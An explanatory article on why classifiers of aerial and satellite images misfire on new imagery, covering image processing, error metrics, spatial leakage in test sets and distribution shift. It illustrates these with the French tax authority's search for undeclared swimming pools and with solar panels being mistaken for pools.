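# Why classifiers of satellite and aerial images fail on new imagery

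## How an aerial photograph becomes a label

Image classifiers are programs that sort pictures into categories after training on examples that people have labelled. Governments and companies run them over satellite and aerial photographs to find things missing from their records. The French tax authority looks for undeclared swimming pools, grid operators look for rooftop solar panels, and insurers check the state of roofs. A classifier that performs well on its developers' own photographs often makes new errors on photographs from another camera, region or year. Some errors arise because two kinds of object look alike from above, some because the imagery has changed, and some because the operator chose to accept false alarms to miss fewer objects. Telling these causes apart requires knowing something about how a photograph becomes an entry on a list and how people score the result.

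### From the aircraft to the map

France's state mapping agency, IGN, for example, explains each step of producing the country's national imagery in its product description, *BD ORTHO® Version 2.0* (2023). Aircraft photograph about a third of the country each year, between April and September, in overlapping frames at roughly 20 cm per pixel. IGN works out the camera's position and tilt for each frame by matching points that appear in several frames and using a few points that surveyors have measured on the ground. Software then combines this information with a digital model of the terrain to remove the distortions caused by relief, tilt and the lens. The result is an orthophoto, an aerial photograph with the geometry of a map. Satellite pictures go through the same kind of correction.

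The terrain model describes only bare ground, so buildings still lean as they did in the original photograph. IGN puts the maximum displacement at 33 to 38% of an object's height, so the roof of a six-metre house can appear about two metres from its true position and hide a strip of garden behind the house.

Colour goes through more processing steps than geometry. IGN processes each *département*, an administrative area, as a unit of several thousand frames. It corrects the light and colour of each frame with a physical model of the sun and the viewing angle, then evens out the whole set, which operators can retouch. After joining the frames along inconspicuous seams, the operators strengthen the colour and contrast of the entire mosaic and sometimes sharpen its edges. The blue of a pool in the finished picture thus depends partly on the water and partly on choices that IGN made for that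 area in that year. Sun glint can also wipe out the blue. IGN places seams to avoid glint on medium-sized water surfaces, but doesn't aim to do so for small ponds.

Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing*, call such influences acquisition conditions. These are the aircraft or satellite, the camera, the processing, and the atmosphere and weather on the day. A vintage is one complete set of photographs of an area from one survey campaign. IGN renews its photographs of only a third of the country each year (IGN presentation, 2025), so the national mosaic always combines several vintages.

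### What one pixel covers

Ground sampling distance is the width on the ground that one pixel covers. Halving it quadruples the number of pixels on an object. The table gives pixel counts for a 4 by 8 metre pool and a single solar module of 1.7 square metres.

| Ground sampling distance | Area of one pixel | Pool, 32 m² | Solar module, 1.7 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.01 m² | 40 × 80 = 3,200 pixels | 170 pixels |
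| 25 cm | 0.0625 m² | 16 × 32 = 512 pixels | 27 pixels |
| 10 m | 100 m² | 0.32 of a pixel | 0.017 of a pixel |

At 10 cm, a person can clearly see the shape of the pool and its surround. At 25 cm, the pool is still a clear rectangle, but a narrow ladder or the joint between two paving slabs is no longer visible. At 10 m, the finest pixel size of the European Sentinel-2 satellites, the pool has no visible shape. It fills at most a third of one pixel, and the recorded colour is an average of water, terrace and lawn. Changing the ground sampling distance also changes the size of every object in pixels. If a network is trained on 10 cm imagery in which pools are 80 pixels long, the same pools will be only 32 pixels long in 25 cm imagery.

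### Tiles, scores and outlines

Classifiers for this work are usually neural networks, which take in small images of a fixed size. In *A crowdsourced dataset of aerial images with annotated solar photovoltaic arrays*, Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2022) cut tiles of 400 by 400 pixels around known solar installations from IGN sheets of 25,000 by 25,000 pixels, each covering 25 square kilometres. At 20 cm per pixel, a tile is 80 metres across, enough for a few houses and their gardens. Covering a whole sheet would take about 3,900 tiles.

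Someone has to label each tile before training. In the same project, online contributors first clicked on any panel they saw, with about ten responses per image. They then traced outlines on the images that had passed this step, about five per image, and the researchers kept the pixels that a large enough share of contributors had enclosed. Some contributors were more cautious than others. The "ground truth" later used to score a network therefore depends on the contributors' votes and a cut-off.

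A network can perform three different tasks on a tile. Classification determines whether the tile contains a pool. Detection also locates each pool, usually with a box around it. Segmentation decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a pool. A tax office that has to link a pool to a property needs more than classification, because knowing that an 80-metre tile contains a pool does not show whose garden it is in.

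*OpenPVMapper* (2026), a national database of French rooftop solar panels, combines two of these tasks. Its software, DeepPVMapper, processes IGN's 20 cm imagery of all 96 *départements* of mainland France. One network classifies each tile, and a second marks the panel pixels in the positive tiles. The software then turns each patch of marked pixels into a polygon with map coordinates. A panel that the classification network misses cannot be recovered later, because its tile never reaches segmentation. An earlier, similar study, *Towards unsupervised assessment with open-source data of the accuracy* (2022), used building footprints to discard stray detections and merge those on the same roof. *An Enriched Automated PV Registry* (2020) also grouped the polygons by address. For a pool, the matching step would use land parcels. This step attributes a patch of pixels to a household.

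A threshold, the score above which a prediction counts as a detection, determines which of the network's outputs become polygons. *Automatic Detection of Solar Photovoltaic Arrays in High Resolution Aerial Imagery* (Malof, Bradbury and colleagues, 2016) describes an older detector from Duke University that computed 102 colour statistics around each pixel and fed them to a random forest, a model that averages the votes of many decision trees. The forest gave each pixel a confidence between 0 and 1. The program kept local peaks above 0.375, grew a region around each peak, joined touching pixels into objects, and gave each object the highest confidence among its pixels. Anyone using the list of objects then chooses the minimum confidence for a detection.

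### Counting the errors

Comparing each prediction with the label gives four possible outcomes. The counts below come from Kasmi and colleagues, who trained a panel classifier on IGN images and tested it on 4,321 other IGN images.

| | Panel present | No panel present |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a panel | 1,818 true positives (TP) | 428 false positives (FP) |
| Classifier reports none | 83 false negatives (FN) | 1,992 true negatives (TN) |

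Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the classifier detects. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 1,818 / 2,246 = 0.81

Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 1,818 / 1,901 = 0.96

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 3,636 / 4,147 = 0.88

The classifier misses about one panel in 23, and nearly one in five of its detections is wrong. F1 doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. If the numbers of false detections (428) and missed panels (83) were swapped, F1 would still be 0.88, but only one detection in 23 would be wrong. That difference matters to anyone who uses the detections to send out tax demands. Panels are also far rarer in real landscapes than in these test images, 44% of which contain one, and precision falls as the object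 gets rarer.

A looser threshold misses fewer objects but produces more false detections. In the Duke test area, which has roughly 1,000 solar arrays, the detector of Malof and colleagues found 70% of the arrays at a precision of 0.6, which implies about 470 false detections. With a looser threshold it found about 90%, but its 900 true detections came with 9,100 false ones. The researchers thought even this second set of detections would be useful as input for a slower, more accurate program.

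Those figures also depend on how closely a detector's outline must match the true one to count as correct. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two outlines share divided by the total area that they cover. The 70% recall above required an index of only 0.1. When the required index was 0.5, recall at the same precision fell to 55%, and at 0.7 the detector never reached that precision. A published score for a pool or panel detector means little unless the reader knows this threshold and whether the score was calculated over tiles, objects or pixels.

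### Why a random split flatters the result

All such scores come from a test set, images that the developers kept out of training. The simplest way to make one is to cut the imagery into tiles and pick some at random. Often, one tile then ends up in the training set and its neighbour in the test set, and both show the same roofing material in the same afternoon's light. Karasiak, Dejoux and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial dependence between training and test sets*, point out that nearby pixels are more alike than distant ones, and that this can lead to overestimates of accuracy.

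*Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment* (Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues, 2022) measures the overestimate for tree species in the Black Forest. The researchers cut drone photographs of 47 sites, each 100 metres square, into tiles about 2.5 metres wide. They trained a segmentation network on a random 80% of the tiles from some sites, then tested it on the remaining tiles from those sites and, separately, on seven sites absent from training. Testing on the remaining tiles overstated the F1 score by 14.6% when training drew on 40 sites, by 17.7% with 25 and by 27.9% with 10. Tiles less than 20 metres apart were especially similar, and some probably showed the same tree crown. Randomly flipping the training images or changing their brightness did not reduce the overestimate.

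Developers of large datasets have run into the same problem. *reBEN* (2024), a revision of the satellite image collection BigEarthNet, replaced the original split because it had produced highly correlated training and test sets. But *Fields of The World* (2024), a dataset of farm field boundaries, compared test patches that touched training patches with test patches that did not, and found no statistically significant difference in any country. That somewhat eases the concern about leakage between neighbouring patches. Both groups came from the same countries and the same collection of imagery, though, so the comparison cannot show how a model would do in a new place.

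There is also a respectable argument against strict separation by place. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) cites work by Wadoux and colleagues, who hold that spatial separation is unsuitable for judging a map's accuracy and can make the map look worse than it is. The Kathmandu study reports scores with and without spatial separation, as bounds on the true score. Kattenborn and colleagues largely accept the objection and say that people have confused two questions. A tax office that wants the error rate of its existing map of one *département* can check a random sample of places there. To learn how well the program will do in the next *département*, it has to test on places not used in training.

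Even keeping test tiles far from training tiles may not show how well a classifier will work on new photographs. In the Black Forest data, distant tiles from one site still resembled each other more than tiles from different sites and flights did, so the researchers recommend testing on several independent acquisitions. Many test sets don't include them. The Duke detector's training and test images all showed Fresno, California, in a single month of 2013. The French panel software had an F1 score of 0.84 on its held-out test, but *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) warns that test-set accuracy substantially overestimates accuracy over the mapped area, and measures precision and recall on the finished map instead.

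### Three kinds of distribution shift

The general name for the trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data its users apply it to. Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The training data follow some joint distribution P(x, y), which one can factor in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Different parts of this expression can change, with different consequences.

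In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The images look different, but a given image would still get the same correct label. The crowdsourced dataset by Kasmi and colleagues includes an unusually clean example, with images of the same solar installations from both Google and IGN that differ in camera, processing and ground sampling distance. Such a shift can still harm a network because the network only approximates the relation between image and label, and only where it had examples. In the later experiment by Kasmi and colleagues, a network trained on the Google images missed most of the panels in the IGN images, even after the researchers had brought both to the same ground sampling distance.

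Prior shift is a change in P(y), here the share of images that contain a swimming pool, while P(x|y) stays the same because pools look as they did before. Moving from a suburb with large gardens to a dense city centre would cause it. It can occur even within one dataset, as in *FLAIR-HUB* (2025), a French land-cover collection where swimming pools make up 0.02% of the labelled pixels in the validation set and 0.04% in the test set. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x), so an ambiguous blue rectangle is less likely to be a pool where pools are scarce. A network that keeps its old scores there will be too confident that the rectangle is a pool.

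Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same image can need a different label. Suppose a law taxes only pools sunk into the ground, and parliament then extends it to large above-ground ones. The correct label for a photograph of a large above-ground pool changes from "not taxable" to "taxable". Comparing new images with old ones will never reveal this shift, because only the law has changed. The only remedy is to relabel the affected examples.

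## The French tax authority's search for undeclared pools

A private swimming pool in France adds to its owner's annual property tax if it is fixed to the ground and can't be moved without being demolished. Owners have to declare new pools themselves, and many don't. Since 2021 the French tax authority, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), has searched for undeclared pools with a program called Foncier innovant, roughly "innovative property taxation". The extra tax goes to local government. Property taxes make up 62.7% of all direct local tax revenue, according to *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences* (Pirès Beaune and Amiel, 2025), a report to the finance committee of the National Assembly.

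### Who built the program

News reports such as The Star's *France taxman deploys AI spy to spot hidden swimming pools* (2022) credit the software to Google and the French consultancy Capgemini. The August 2022 press kit from the tax authority (DGFiP), *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude*, describes their roles in more detail. Capgemini advised the authority and managed the technical work. Google supplied the cloud computing and the services for developing the models, which are built on open-source components. The DGFiP owns the finished models and runs them itself.

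Only IGN's public photographs go to the cloud. The authority gets back the outlines of pools and buildings with their map coordinates, and matches them with tax files inside its own system. In December 2021, replying to *Projet « Foncier innovant »*, a written question from the deputy Jean-Jacques Gaultier, the finance ministry promised that the contractors would have no access to tax data. Another deputy, Christophe Barthès, claimed in *Foncier innovant*, a question of February 2023, that the contractors had sent bulk data processing to Madagascar. In its reply, the ministry did not address that claim and repeated that contractors took part only while the tools were being built.

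According to a Sénat summary of April 2024, the pool search was one of only two French state anti-fraud projects that used deep learning, the kind of neural network described above. The other is used to look for drugs in the post.

### From photograph to letter

IGN photographs the whole country every three years at 25 cm per pixel, according to Pirès Beaune and Amiel, or slightly finer by IGN's own account. Either resolution is enough to trace a pool's outline. The three-year cycle matters more, because a pool dug just after the aircraft passes can go undetected by the program until the next flight. Barthès objected that the cadastral surveyors, who keep the land map up to date, had used the same photographs at the same intervals since 1998 and also knew the ground.

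The DGFiP described the processing steps in June 2024, in slides for a European conference on land registers, PCC's *Using and harnessing Artificial Intelligence in the cadastre* (2024). After the network extracts an outline, software cleans up its shape, shifts it to fit the cadastre, the official map of land parcels, and identifies the parcel it falls on. The software then compares the outline with the map to find buildings and pools that nobody has drawn, and with the tax records to find those that nobody has taxed. A detection that disagrees with the tax records is flagged for an official in the *département* to check on screen. If the official agrees, the owner receives a request to declare the pool on the tax website.

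Errors can occur at several of these steps. The outlined object may not be a pool. A real pool may be assigned to the wrong parcel, which according to Pirès Beaune and Amiel happens when it lies closer to the neighbour's house than to its owner's. Even a correctly located pool may turn out not to be taxable, since a photograph does not always show whether it is fixed to the ground. Officials often have to settle this with the owner.

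### The trial and the national campaign

The trial began in autumn 2021 in nine *départements* that together had nearly 20% of the taxed pools in mainland France. The DGFiP published these results in August 2022:

| *Département* | Newly taxed pools | All taxed pools | New as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpes-Maritimes | 1,229 | 47,370 | 2.6% |
| Ardèche | 2,575 | 20,076 | 12.8% |
| Bouches-du-Rhône | 7,244 | 97,667 | 7.4% |
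| Maine-et-Loire | 553 | 8,748 | 6.3% |
| Morbihan | 591 | 7,238 | 8.2% |
| Rhône | 2,432 | 42,009 | 5.8% |
| Haute-Savoie | 984 | 15,556 | 6.3% |
| Var | 3,809 | 101,517 | 3.8% |
| Vendée | 939 | 19,129 | 4.9% |
| Total | 20,356 | 359,310 | 5.7% |

The newly found pools brought in about €4.1 million in property tax for 2022, or roughly €200 each, and another €5.7 million in back tax for earlier years. The authority can charge up to four times the annual amount, depending on when the owner built the pool or bought the house.

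The tax authority then extended the search to all 96 *départements* of mainland France and Corsica. According to the PCC slides, officials received 208,800 detected pools in the national campaign of 2022 and validated 148,700 as taxable. Pirès Beaune and Amiel report that the authority had contacted more than 120,000 owners by June 2023. The 148,700 may include the 20,356 pools from the trial, which would leave about 128,000, consistent with the number of owners contacted. In Corsica, according to the regional press, the search found more than 3,000 untaxed pools worth €600,000. The search did not reach the overseas *départements* until the end of 2024, partly because the authority was waiting for new photographs and partly because the network mistook blue roofs for pools.

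The DGFiP expected about €40 million from the national campaign. The Connexion's *How French tax officials are using AI to track fraud* later put the sum at €40 to 50 million. The press kit put the cost of the whole project, including the work on buildings, at €24 million for 2021 to 2023. By 2025 the total had risen to €35.17 million, of which the state had spent €31.11 million by the end of 2024.

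Two senators, Didier Rambaud and Sylvie Vermeillet, concluded in April 2024 that the sums billed to owners already covered the initial investment almost twice over. That is right if one adds the trial's €10 million to the expected €40 million and divides by the original budget. Dividing by the later budget gives about 1.4, though part of that budget pays for a building search that had not yet brought in much. The comparison is also slightly odd because the state pays for the program and the communes get the tax. The DGFiP's budget covers training and the staff it recruited for the project, but the press kit does not mention the time local officials spend checking flags. They opened and rejected about 60,000 in 2022.

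Those officials seem to think the time was well spent. The tax office of the Puy-de-Dôme told the two deputies that its teams were reluctant at first but found that the tool did save them time. France Urbaine, an association of large cities, argued that the tool should be compared with what the same money would have achieved through inspections on the ground. That seems the right test, but neither the association nor the deputies give a figure for those inspections.

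### From pools to buildings

The authority also planned from the start to find undeclared buildings and redraw them on the cadastre from the photographs, but this has gone more slowly. The Connexion quoted Jérôme Fournel, the head of the authority, as calling the first experiments "far from conclusive". He said that outlines transferred automatically to the map were less accurate than a surveyor's, and that the error rate would have to be very low before the authority tried a new function.

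The search for buildings started in a third of the *départements* in 2024, together with a second search for pools that had been absent from the first campaign. By May 2025 detection there was complete and requests were going out to owners. The search was about to start in another third, with the last third to follow in 2026. In October slides, DGFiP (2025) announced that about 280,000 new objects from the first third would appear on the cadastral map at the end of the year. They go into separate layers for buildings and pools "seen from the sky", apart from what surveyors have measured. Many of these objects may already be taxed.

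The Connexion's *French tax authorities expand AI checks for undeclared property expansions*, citing the broadcaster FranceInfo, reports that the authority expects to find hundreds of thousands of undeclared sheds, verandas and other structures in 2026 and aims to recover around €100 million. Figures for confirmed buildings and tax recovered in this campaign do not appear to be public yet.

### Where the solar-panel story comes from

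The claim that the program mistook solar panels for swimming pools comes from a trade union, CGT Finances publiques, which represents tax officials. Its national secretary, Frédéric Scalbert, gave an interview to the newspaper *Le Figaro* in 2022, during the trial. The Connexion's *How French tax authorities are tracking undeclared swimming pools* quotes it at length in English. Scalbert said that the program had identified blue farm tarpaulins and industrial tanks of farm liquids as pools, and also solar panels "as soon as there are more than a few of them". He said it had measured one real pool as 56 square metres when it was 28, and that shadows from trees or houses could hide a pool completely. The union put the error rate as high as 30% in some cases.

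The DGFiP replied that the percentage varied between *départements*, came from a test phase and was "not at all indicative of the final performance". On the mismeasured pool, it said that tax depends on the area the owner declares or, failing that, on an area an official works out from the photograph, so tax would never be based on the program's measurement alone. It added that it was sending requests for information at this stage, and that owners could contest any tax. In the replies that The Connexion quotes, the DGFiP does not deny that the program had confused panels, tarpaulins or tanks with pools.

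Scalbert had a stake in the argument. Full-time posts for cadastral surveyors fell from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025, and the union, CGT Finances publiques, feared that the program would eliminate the rest. In its magazine in mid-2022, the union accused the authority of wanting to confine surveyors to desk work, described the first results as far from satisfactory, and reported that members were boycotting the trial on buildings. The error rate and the claim about solar panels come from the interview and do not appear in the magazine article.

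The example appeared in parliament three years later. The deputies Pirès Beaune and Amiel explain that the program can mistake an object for a taxable construction, and give the example of a farm tarpaulin or solar panels "taken for a pool or a roof". It is unclear from this wording whether panels were taken for pools, roofs or both. The deputies name no source for the example, and since they had heard from both the unions and the tax authority, they may be confirming Scalbert's account or only repeating it.

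The public evidence that Foncier innovant mistook solar panels for pools, its best-known error, is one union official's statement and one ambiguous sentence in a parliamentary report. The claim is still quite believable, because the authority has admitted a similar confusion with blue roofs and had little reason to let a false accusation pass. Nobody has published a count, so panels might account for a third of the false detections or for only a handful of memorable ones.

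### Four error figures

Four percentages circulate as measures of how well the program works, and they have different denominators.

| Figure | Who gave it | When | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% wrong "in some cases" | CGT, quoted by The Connexion | Trial | Not stated |
| 29% rejected | Arithmetic from the PCC slides | National campaign of 2022 | 60,100 of the 208,800 flags sent to officials |
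| Over 60% false positives | DGFiP, quoted by Pirès Beaune and Amiel | Published June 2025, campaign not stated | "Automatic detections", number not stated |
| Over 94% confirmed | DGFiP press kit | Trial | Owners contacted after an official's check, number not stated |

The 94% confirmation rate and the 29% error rate are compatible because officials threw out the obvious mistakes before anyone wrote to an owner. Most owners who received letters therefore did have a taxable pool. If 94% of owners had also confirmed in the national campaign, about 67% of the original flags would have turned out to be taxable pools. Assuming one owner per pool, the 20,356 confirmed pools of the trial imply that up to 1,300 people received a letter they should not have.

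The union's 30% and the 29% of 2022 may be close only by coincidence, because the union's figure is a worst case from a few places and the 2022 figure is a national average. Some rejected flags may also have been real pools that were not taxable, rather than panels or tarpaulins. Even so, the national figure gives little support to the DGFiP's assurance that the rate from the trial would not last. The Connexion reported "a very low level of error" in the national results, which can only be true of the flags that remained after officials had finished checking.

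It is harder to tell what the figure of over 60% measures. For the 2022 campaign, it is unlikely to be the error rate for everything the network detected before the comparison with tax records. The nine trial *départements* had 359,310 taxed pools, nearly a fifth of the total, so mainland France had about 1.8 million. If the network found all of these and the 148,700 undeclared ones, it would need almost 3 million false detections for 60% of its detections to be wrong. Comparing them with the tax records would not remove them, since a tarpaulin mistaken for a pool has no tax record to match, so they would have reached the officials, who received only 208,800 flags.

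The comparison removes correct detections of declared pools but leaves the mistakes in, so mistakes make up a larger share of what the officials see. On the same assumptions, the 60,100 rejected flags from 2022 would be about 3% of everything the network detected and 29% of what the officials saw.

The 60% figure more likely comes from a later campaign. The first search had already cleared much of the backlog of undeclared pools, so a second one would find fewer. If it produced the same 60,100 false flags but found only 40,000 taxable pools, its false positive rate would be 60%. The figure may also include buildings, which are harder to detect, and Pirès Beaune and Amiel also count a pool assigned to the wrong neighbour as a false positive. The DGFiP told them that it had accepted a high rate to miss fewer undeclared pools, and it may have changed the threshold between campaigns. Any of these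 could explain the figure, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which does, so the difference between 29% in 2022 and over 60% in 2025 doesn't show that the program got worse.

All four figures leave out the pools that the program missed, such as the ones in Scalbert's shadows. Its recall is unknown.

No public test shows how much of the error came from distribution shift. The DGFiP said the error rate varied between *départements*. Distribution shift might be one cause, since IGN processes the colour of each *département* separately, but the rate would vary even if the network performed equally well on every photograph, because the number of undeclared pools also varied. If the network produced 20 false flags for every 1,000 taxed pools everywhere, about 14% of flags would be false in the Ardèche, where the trial found 128 new pools per 1,000, and 43% in the Alpes-Maritimes, where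 it found 26 per 1,000. To separate the causes, someone would have to sort the rejected flags by what the object really was and by the set of photographs it came from, and compare the rates.

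## Why a solar panel can look like a pool

From above, solar panels and swimming pools can look alike in colour, shape and size. Pool water looks blue because it absorbs red light and often lies over a blue lining. Many solar panels look blue because of the anti-reflective coating on their silicon cells, though newer ones tend to be black. Both are straight-edged rectangles on or beside a house. Twenty solar modules of 1.7 square metres cover 34 square metres, almost the same as a 4 by 8 metre pool. That fits the account of union official Frédéric Scalbert, who said groups of panels had confused the French program. A pool usually has a pale stone rim, and a group of panels may have metal frames or a pale roof around it. Water and glass can both reflect the sun as a white patch.

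The table lists the main differences and what remains of them in an ordinary colour photograph.

| Feature | Pool | Rooftop panels | Colour photograph at 20 to 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner lines | Few or none | A frame every 1 to 1.7 m | Faint or absent |
| Height | Ground level | Usually 3 m or more above ground | Absent |
| Slope | Level | Usually the slope of the roof | Slight hints from shading |
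| Shadow | Narrow strip along the rim | Almost none if flush with the roof | A pixel or two at most |
| Surroundings | Terrace or lawn | Roof | Clear |
| Near infrared, just beyond visible red | Water absorbs most of it | Silicon absorbs most of it | Absent |

The frames of two neighbouring modules and the gap between them are together less than 10 cm wide, so a 20 cm pixel blends them with the dark cells on either side. IGN's cameras measure colour on pixels two or three times as wide as those for brightness, and software merges the two, as Garioud, Peillet and colleagues explain in *FLAIR #1* (2022), a collection of labelled IGN photographs. A photograph with 20 cm pixels therefore has only one colour measurement every 40 to 60 cm, or about two across a module one metre wide.

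CBS, the Dutch statistics office, reports that researchers could not make out panels at 50 cm per pixel. Models trained on 25 cm images performed poorly, and the researchers moved to 10 cm. Clear grid lines can't be essential for identifying panels, though, because France's national panel database comes from 20 cm photographs.

A person looking at the picture relies mostly on the surroundings. A blue rectangle with roof tiles on all sides is almost certainly not a pool, and a photograph at 20 cm resolution is sharp enough to show the tiles. Panels on the ground in a garden are harder to judge. The photograph has enough information to tell most rooftop panels from pools, but a network may not have learned to use it.

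### Learning only "blue rectangle"

Suppose a developer trains a network on tiles with pools and tiles with lawns, roads and red roofs. Nearly every blue rectangle in these images is a pool, so a network that responds only to blue rectangles will be right almost every time. On similar test tiles, it will score about as well as a network that also uses the surroundings. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that works in the training data but isn't what the developer meant it to recognise.

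The arithmetic of training shows why the shortcut persists. Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For a tile with label y (1 for a pool, 0 for none) and predicted probability p, the usual loss is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The slope of L with respect to the network's raw score is p − y. This is close to zero for tiles that the network already classifies correctly and confidently, so they barely change the network.

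A network trained on 10,000 tiles, half of them with pools, might assign a pool probability of 0.99 to any tile with a blue rectangle and 0.01 to the rest. If no tile contains a solar panel, the total loss is about 100, and learning to recognise panels would not lower it. If ten of the tiles without pools contain blue panels, each adds a loss of 4.6, and together they account for nearly a third of the new total. Even a few labelled panels therefore push the network towards another feature, although it may memorise those ten tiles instead. Developers often add look-alikes to the training set for this reason.

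Some developers have designed their models to use colour as a shortcut. *How We Accurately Tagged 38.000 Flemish Private Swimming Pools* (2017) describes a model built by Rockestate, a Belgian property-data company, which used aerial images at 40 cm per pixel. The company cut out each property, applied a blue filter and counted the pixels in each colour range. A random forest combined these counts with facts such as the type of house. The counts don't record where the pixels are, so several scattered blue objects can produce the same counts as one pool.

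The model found 90% of the labelled pools and predicted about 38,000 pools among 2 million buildings. Rockestate had no labels for most of these properties and judged the total by whether it seemed reasonable, so nobody knows how many of the 38,000 were tarpaulins or panels. The company did set out to remove the house from each picture, which would also have removed any panels on its roof.

### Why every object gets a score

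A fixed list of classes adds to the problem. The list in *FLAIR #1* has 19 classes, including swimming pools, buildings, water and greenhouses, but no solar panels. A network using this list computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a panel gets a raw score of 2 for pool, 1 for building, 0.5 for water and −3 for each of the other 16 classes. The probability of a pool is then 59%. Lowering all 19 scores by 5 would still give 59%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. They therefore can't show that the object resembles nothing on the list.

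The list does include a class called "other", but the annotators used it for pixels they could not identify. Garioud and colleagues gave it no weight in training, so their network was not trained to recognize it.

A missing class doesn't always lead to an error. If the annotators labelled roofs with panels as buildings, a network could learn to treat the panels as part of the building. A detector with the classes "pool" and "no pool" can also learn to label panels "no pool", but it still has no way to mark an object as unfamiliar. The risk of error is greater for objects that are both missing from the list of classes and rare in the training images.

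Rodríguez-Cuenca and Alonso (2014), in *Semi-Automatic Detection of Swimming Pools from Aerial High-Resolution Images and LIDAR Data*, divided a photograph of Alcalá de Henares in Spain into patches and classified them as pools, buildings, vegetation, roads or bare soil. Their method calculated a share of uncertainty for each patch but still assigned the patch to its most probable class. They used five classes instead of two because they expected errors if very different surfaces were grouped into a single non-pool class.

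### False pools in a single photograph

The same researchers noticed that pools reflect a lot of blue light and little red, and turned this into an index:

(blue − red) / (blue + red)

Shadows also got high values. Dividing by the sum cancels out brightness, so a bright pixel with blue at 180 and red at 90 gets the same value, 0.33, as a dark one with blue at 60 and red at 30. A dark blue solar panel with those proportions would also get 0.33. The researchers had to make a separate map of shadows and reclassify the dark patches that their method had labelled as pools.

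They compared their method with three others. The figures below count pixels, and the photograph has about 1,050 pool pixels at one metre each.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Blue–red index, with height and other data | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| The same method with a water index using near infrared | 25.7% | 15.5% |
| Support vector machine, a trained classifier | 70.3% | 91.6% |
| Mahalanobis classifier, which compares pixels with each class's typical colours | 91.5% | 18.0% |

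The Mahalanobis classifier labelled more than 4,000 background pixels as pool, mostly in shadows and on some buildings. The version with the water index also produced false pools on buildings and in vegetation. All these errors occurred in one photograph of one town, so a change of camera, season or place cannot explain them.

Solar panels can cause errors in the same way without any distribution shift. A network may mistake a panel for a pool even in the photographs it was trained on, and matching the colours of new photographs to the old ones would not correct that. Such errors can still become more common as more households install panels.

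### What panel detectors mistake for panels

Programs that look for solar panels can also mistake other objects for them. In *Roofpedia*, Wu and Biljecki (2021) mapped solar and planted roofs in 17 cities, mainly from satellite images. They checked the solar results by hand in eight neighbourhoods. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Neighbourhood | Solar roofs reported | Correct | False | False share of reports |
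|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin 1 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Berlin 2 | 43 | 28 | 15 | 35% |
| Copenhagen | 12 | 7 | 5 | 42% |
| Marseille | 79 | 72 | 7 | 9% |
| Melbourne | 59 | 36 | 23 | 39% |
| New York 1 | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| New York 2 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 11% |
| Washington, D.C. | 51 | 37 | 14 | 27% |
| Total | 387 | 302 | 85 | 22% |

Wu and Biljecki give an average false positive rate of 1%, but they divide by all the buildings in each neighbourhood. More than one in five of the roofs that the program labelled as solar had no panels.

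Skylights caused most of the false detections in Berlin and Washington, and the researchers say people also struggle to tell them from panels. In Marseille, the program mistook windows for panels on tall buildings that appear to lean in the images, and in Melbourne it made the same mistake with stadium seats. The researchers describe the general pattern as dark rectangles with a white border, which would also fit many swimming pools. They left Marseille and Washington out of the final registry because of image quality and features such as dense skylights.

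The program also discarded detections that did not touch a building on the map, because car parks can have a grid pattern like that of panels. This step would also have removed garden pools, so we can't tell from the results how often the network mistook them for panels. A pool detector could apply the opposite rule and discard detections on buildings. That should remove most rooftop panels, but also rooftop pools. Some panels near the edge of a roof would remain, because buildings lean in an orthophoto and don't line up exactly with the map.

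Early versions of another panel detector also mistook similar-looking objects for panels. To reduce these errors, Parhar, Sawasaki and colleagues (2022), in *HyperionSolarNet Solar Panel Detection from Aerial Images*, collected pictures of skylights, pedestrian crossings and the sides of tall buildings and labelled them as having no panels. The classifier still mistook some skylights for panels in a later test on 2,243 tiles from Berkeley, California. Its recall was 0.91 and its precision was 0.82, which implies about 60 false detections.

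General-purpose AI models that accept pictures and text make similar errors. In *Retrieval-Guided Photovoltaic Inventory Estimation from Satellite Imagery for Distribution Grid Planning* (2026), Guo, Mai and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, about solar panels in satellite images from 12 places. Both models reported panels in the upper right of an image from Tacoma, Washington, that contained none. The researchers think the models mistook dark rectangles, caused by shading or the shape of the roof, for panels. In an image from Sydney, GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake and took real panels for windows or part of a façade. These interpretations rely partly on the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

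GPT-4o gave the correct answer for the Tacoma image when the researchers also supplied images of similar rooftops with checked labels. Across all 12 places, these examples raised its accuracy at deciding whether an image contained panels from 93.6% to 95.4%. GPT-5.2, without such examples, reached 85.9%.

### What near infrared and height add

Healthy vegetation reflects near infrared strongly, while water and silicon absorb most of it. Adding a near-infrared channel should therefore help to separate pools and panels from lawns and trees, but it may help less to separate pools from panels. Rodríguez-Cuenca and Alonso found that pools reflected least in the red, unlike rivers and lakes, which reflected least in the near infrared. This probably explains why the water index missed three-quarters of the pool pixels in their test. However, the test covered only a small area, and a network that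 receives near infrared along with the three colours might use it better than a fixed formula does.

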